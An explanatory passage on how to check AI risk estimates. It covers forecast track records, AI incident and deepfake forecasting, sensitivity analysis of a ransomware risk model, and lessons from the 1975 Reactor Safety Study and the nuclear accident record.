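Forecasts about the next few months can provide a track record long before anyone can check a forecast about catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 30% chance, another gives each a 60% chance, and 12 of them happen. The evidence then favours the second forecaster by about 47 to 1. By comparison, 147 quiet years favoured one of the two epidemic models over the other by only 20 to 1.

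It is less clear how far accuracy on short-term questions carries over to estimates of catastrophic risk. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was initially 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Within each group, some estimates differed by a factor of 50 or more, so accuracy in predicting laboratory results did little to settle how high the outbreak risk was.

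Incident counts also suit short-term forecasts. Sidhu and colleagues note that incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. In one early attempt, a hackathon team used the AI Incident Database to forecast each year's total from earlier years' data. They compared their forecasts with a naive baseline, which took the average of the last three years and scaled it up by recent growth.

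| Year | Team's forecast | Naive baseline | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | Closer than the team's | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 128 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 160 | 215 |

The team's forecasts missed by an average of 16 incidents and the baseline's by 26. The baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the team's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The baseline is also easy to beat when counts are rising quickly, because it is an average of past years. Incidents rose by 52% in 2023, and assuming the same growth again would have given a forecast of 227 for 2024, almost as close as the team's 204.

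The team also used knowledge that a forecaster at the end of 2021 wouldn't have had. They built in a change of trend at 2021 because they had seen incidents rise faster afterwards, and they widened their uncertainty ranges until all three actual counts fell inside. The ranges' success on those years is therefore no evidence that they are reliable.

The team forecast 302 incidents for 2025 before the year's total was known. The AI Index later counted 362, although its count for 2024 was also somewhat higher than the team's. The forecasts were too low in all four years, which suggests that the team's method adjusts slowly when growth accelerates. Even a perfect forecast would predict only the number of recorded incidents, which can differ from the number that happen.

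The choice of statistical method can matter more than the data. Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to forecast deepfake incidents over 12 months, all from the same series:

| Forecast per month | 95% range | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |
| 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Incidents level off |
| 16.4 | 12 to 21 | The rise continues |

The lowest and highest ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. Abraham and colleagues averaged the three forecasts to get 9.3 a month, but the average hides a disagreement about whether the problem is getting better or worse. A year of new data could show which method to drop, if people keep recording deepfakes the same way.

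### Checks inside the risk model

Some checks don't require knowing what happened. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result moves. SaferAI's ransomware baseline assumes 10 groups, each making 200 attempts a year. The number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40, which gives an estimated loss of between about $10 million and $410 million. SaferAI's three ways of estimating the attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400, which would give a narrower range of $77 million to $205 million. An analyst with time to investigate only one of these inputs should therefore choose the number of groups.

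Jackson and colleagues add that if a result barely changes when an input varies widely, errors in that input matter less. They also suggest checking whether the ranking of the factors is stable. Analysts can measure each factor's contribution with Shapley values, which divide a total change among its causes by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. If one group of experts finds that AI increases risk mainly by helping attackers get into networks, and another finds that it mainly raises the number of attempts, the risk model isn't a reliable guide to which safeguard to buy.

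Comparisons between estimates and what happened have to use the same level of AI ability. In SaferAI's study with human experts, help with gaining administrator rights accounted for most of the increase in attack success with the best AI of late 2025. With more capable AI, the increase was spread more evenly across the steps of an attack. That change in the ranking of the steps may be a correct prediction about more capable AI.

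A risk model can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. If it leaves out attacks by unsupervised AI agents, varying its estimate of the number of criminal groups will not reveal the gap, and experts who share mistaken assumptions will produce a very stable ranking. Sensitivity analysis helps decide which numbers to improve, but only outside evidence can show whether the model's structure is right.

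### The Reactor Safety Study and the nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare a famous risk estimate with what happened. Until the mid-1960s, the case for reactor safety was that physical barriers would contain the radiation even in the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were unlikely enough, so they needed probabilities.

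The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study's methods were valuable but that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

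Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling. Before the study, regulators had concentrated on spectacular failures such as the sudden break of a large pipe. The study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk, and the accident involved both.

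SaferAI's researchers cite this as evidence that people can learn something important from even a flawed estimate. That seems right about the ranking of causes, but the accident was evidence against the study's total. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5% if the risk was one in 20,000 per reactor-year and 22% if it was one in 2,000, so the accident was about nine times as likely under the higher figure.

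The estimate looks better against the later record. Reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one core melt. Three major accidents at power stations, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted or destroyed the cores of five reactors. If the figure were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The comparison is rough because the study analysed two American reactors and never claimed to cover a Soviet design like Chernobyl's. Still, the estimate was within a factor of about five, even though the study's own sponsor had disowned it.

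AI analysts can copy much of the approach. The study listed its assumptions, so critics could challenge a particular data source or calculation, and later analysts could correct it. The commission rejected the total but kept the method, which is now central to nuclear regulation. AI risk models could likewise be useful even while their totals are unreliable, especially for showing which steps deserve attention.

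The failure rates of reactor pumps and valves remained useful for years because operators kept using similar equipment. A hundred reactors also produce a hundred reactor-years of evidence every year. Human attackers, unlike valves, change their methods when defenders close off the old ones.

AI analysts might collect evidence faster by counting runs instead of years, but the 3 ÷ n formula requires independent runs, and copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses. A popular system can complete millions of tasks in a day, and if the runs were independent, three million without a disaster would limit the risk to one in a million per run. But a new kind of attack or a faulty update could affect every copy of a model at once, however many uneventful runs came before. At Fukushima, a single tsunami similarly led to meltdowns in three reactors that had run for decades without a meltdown.
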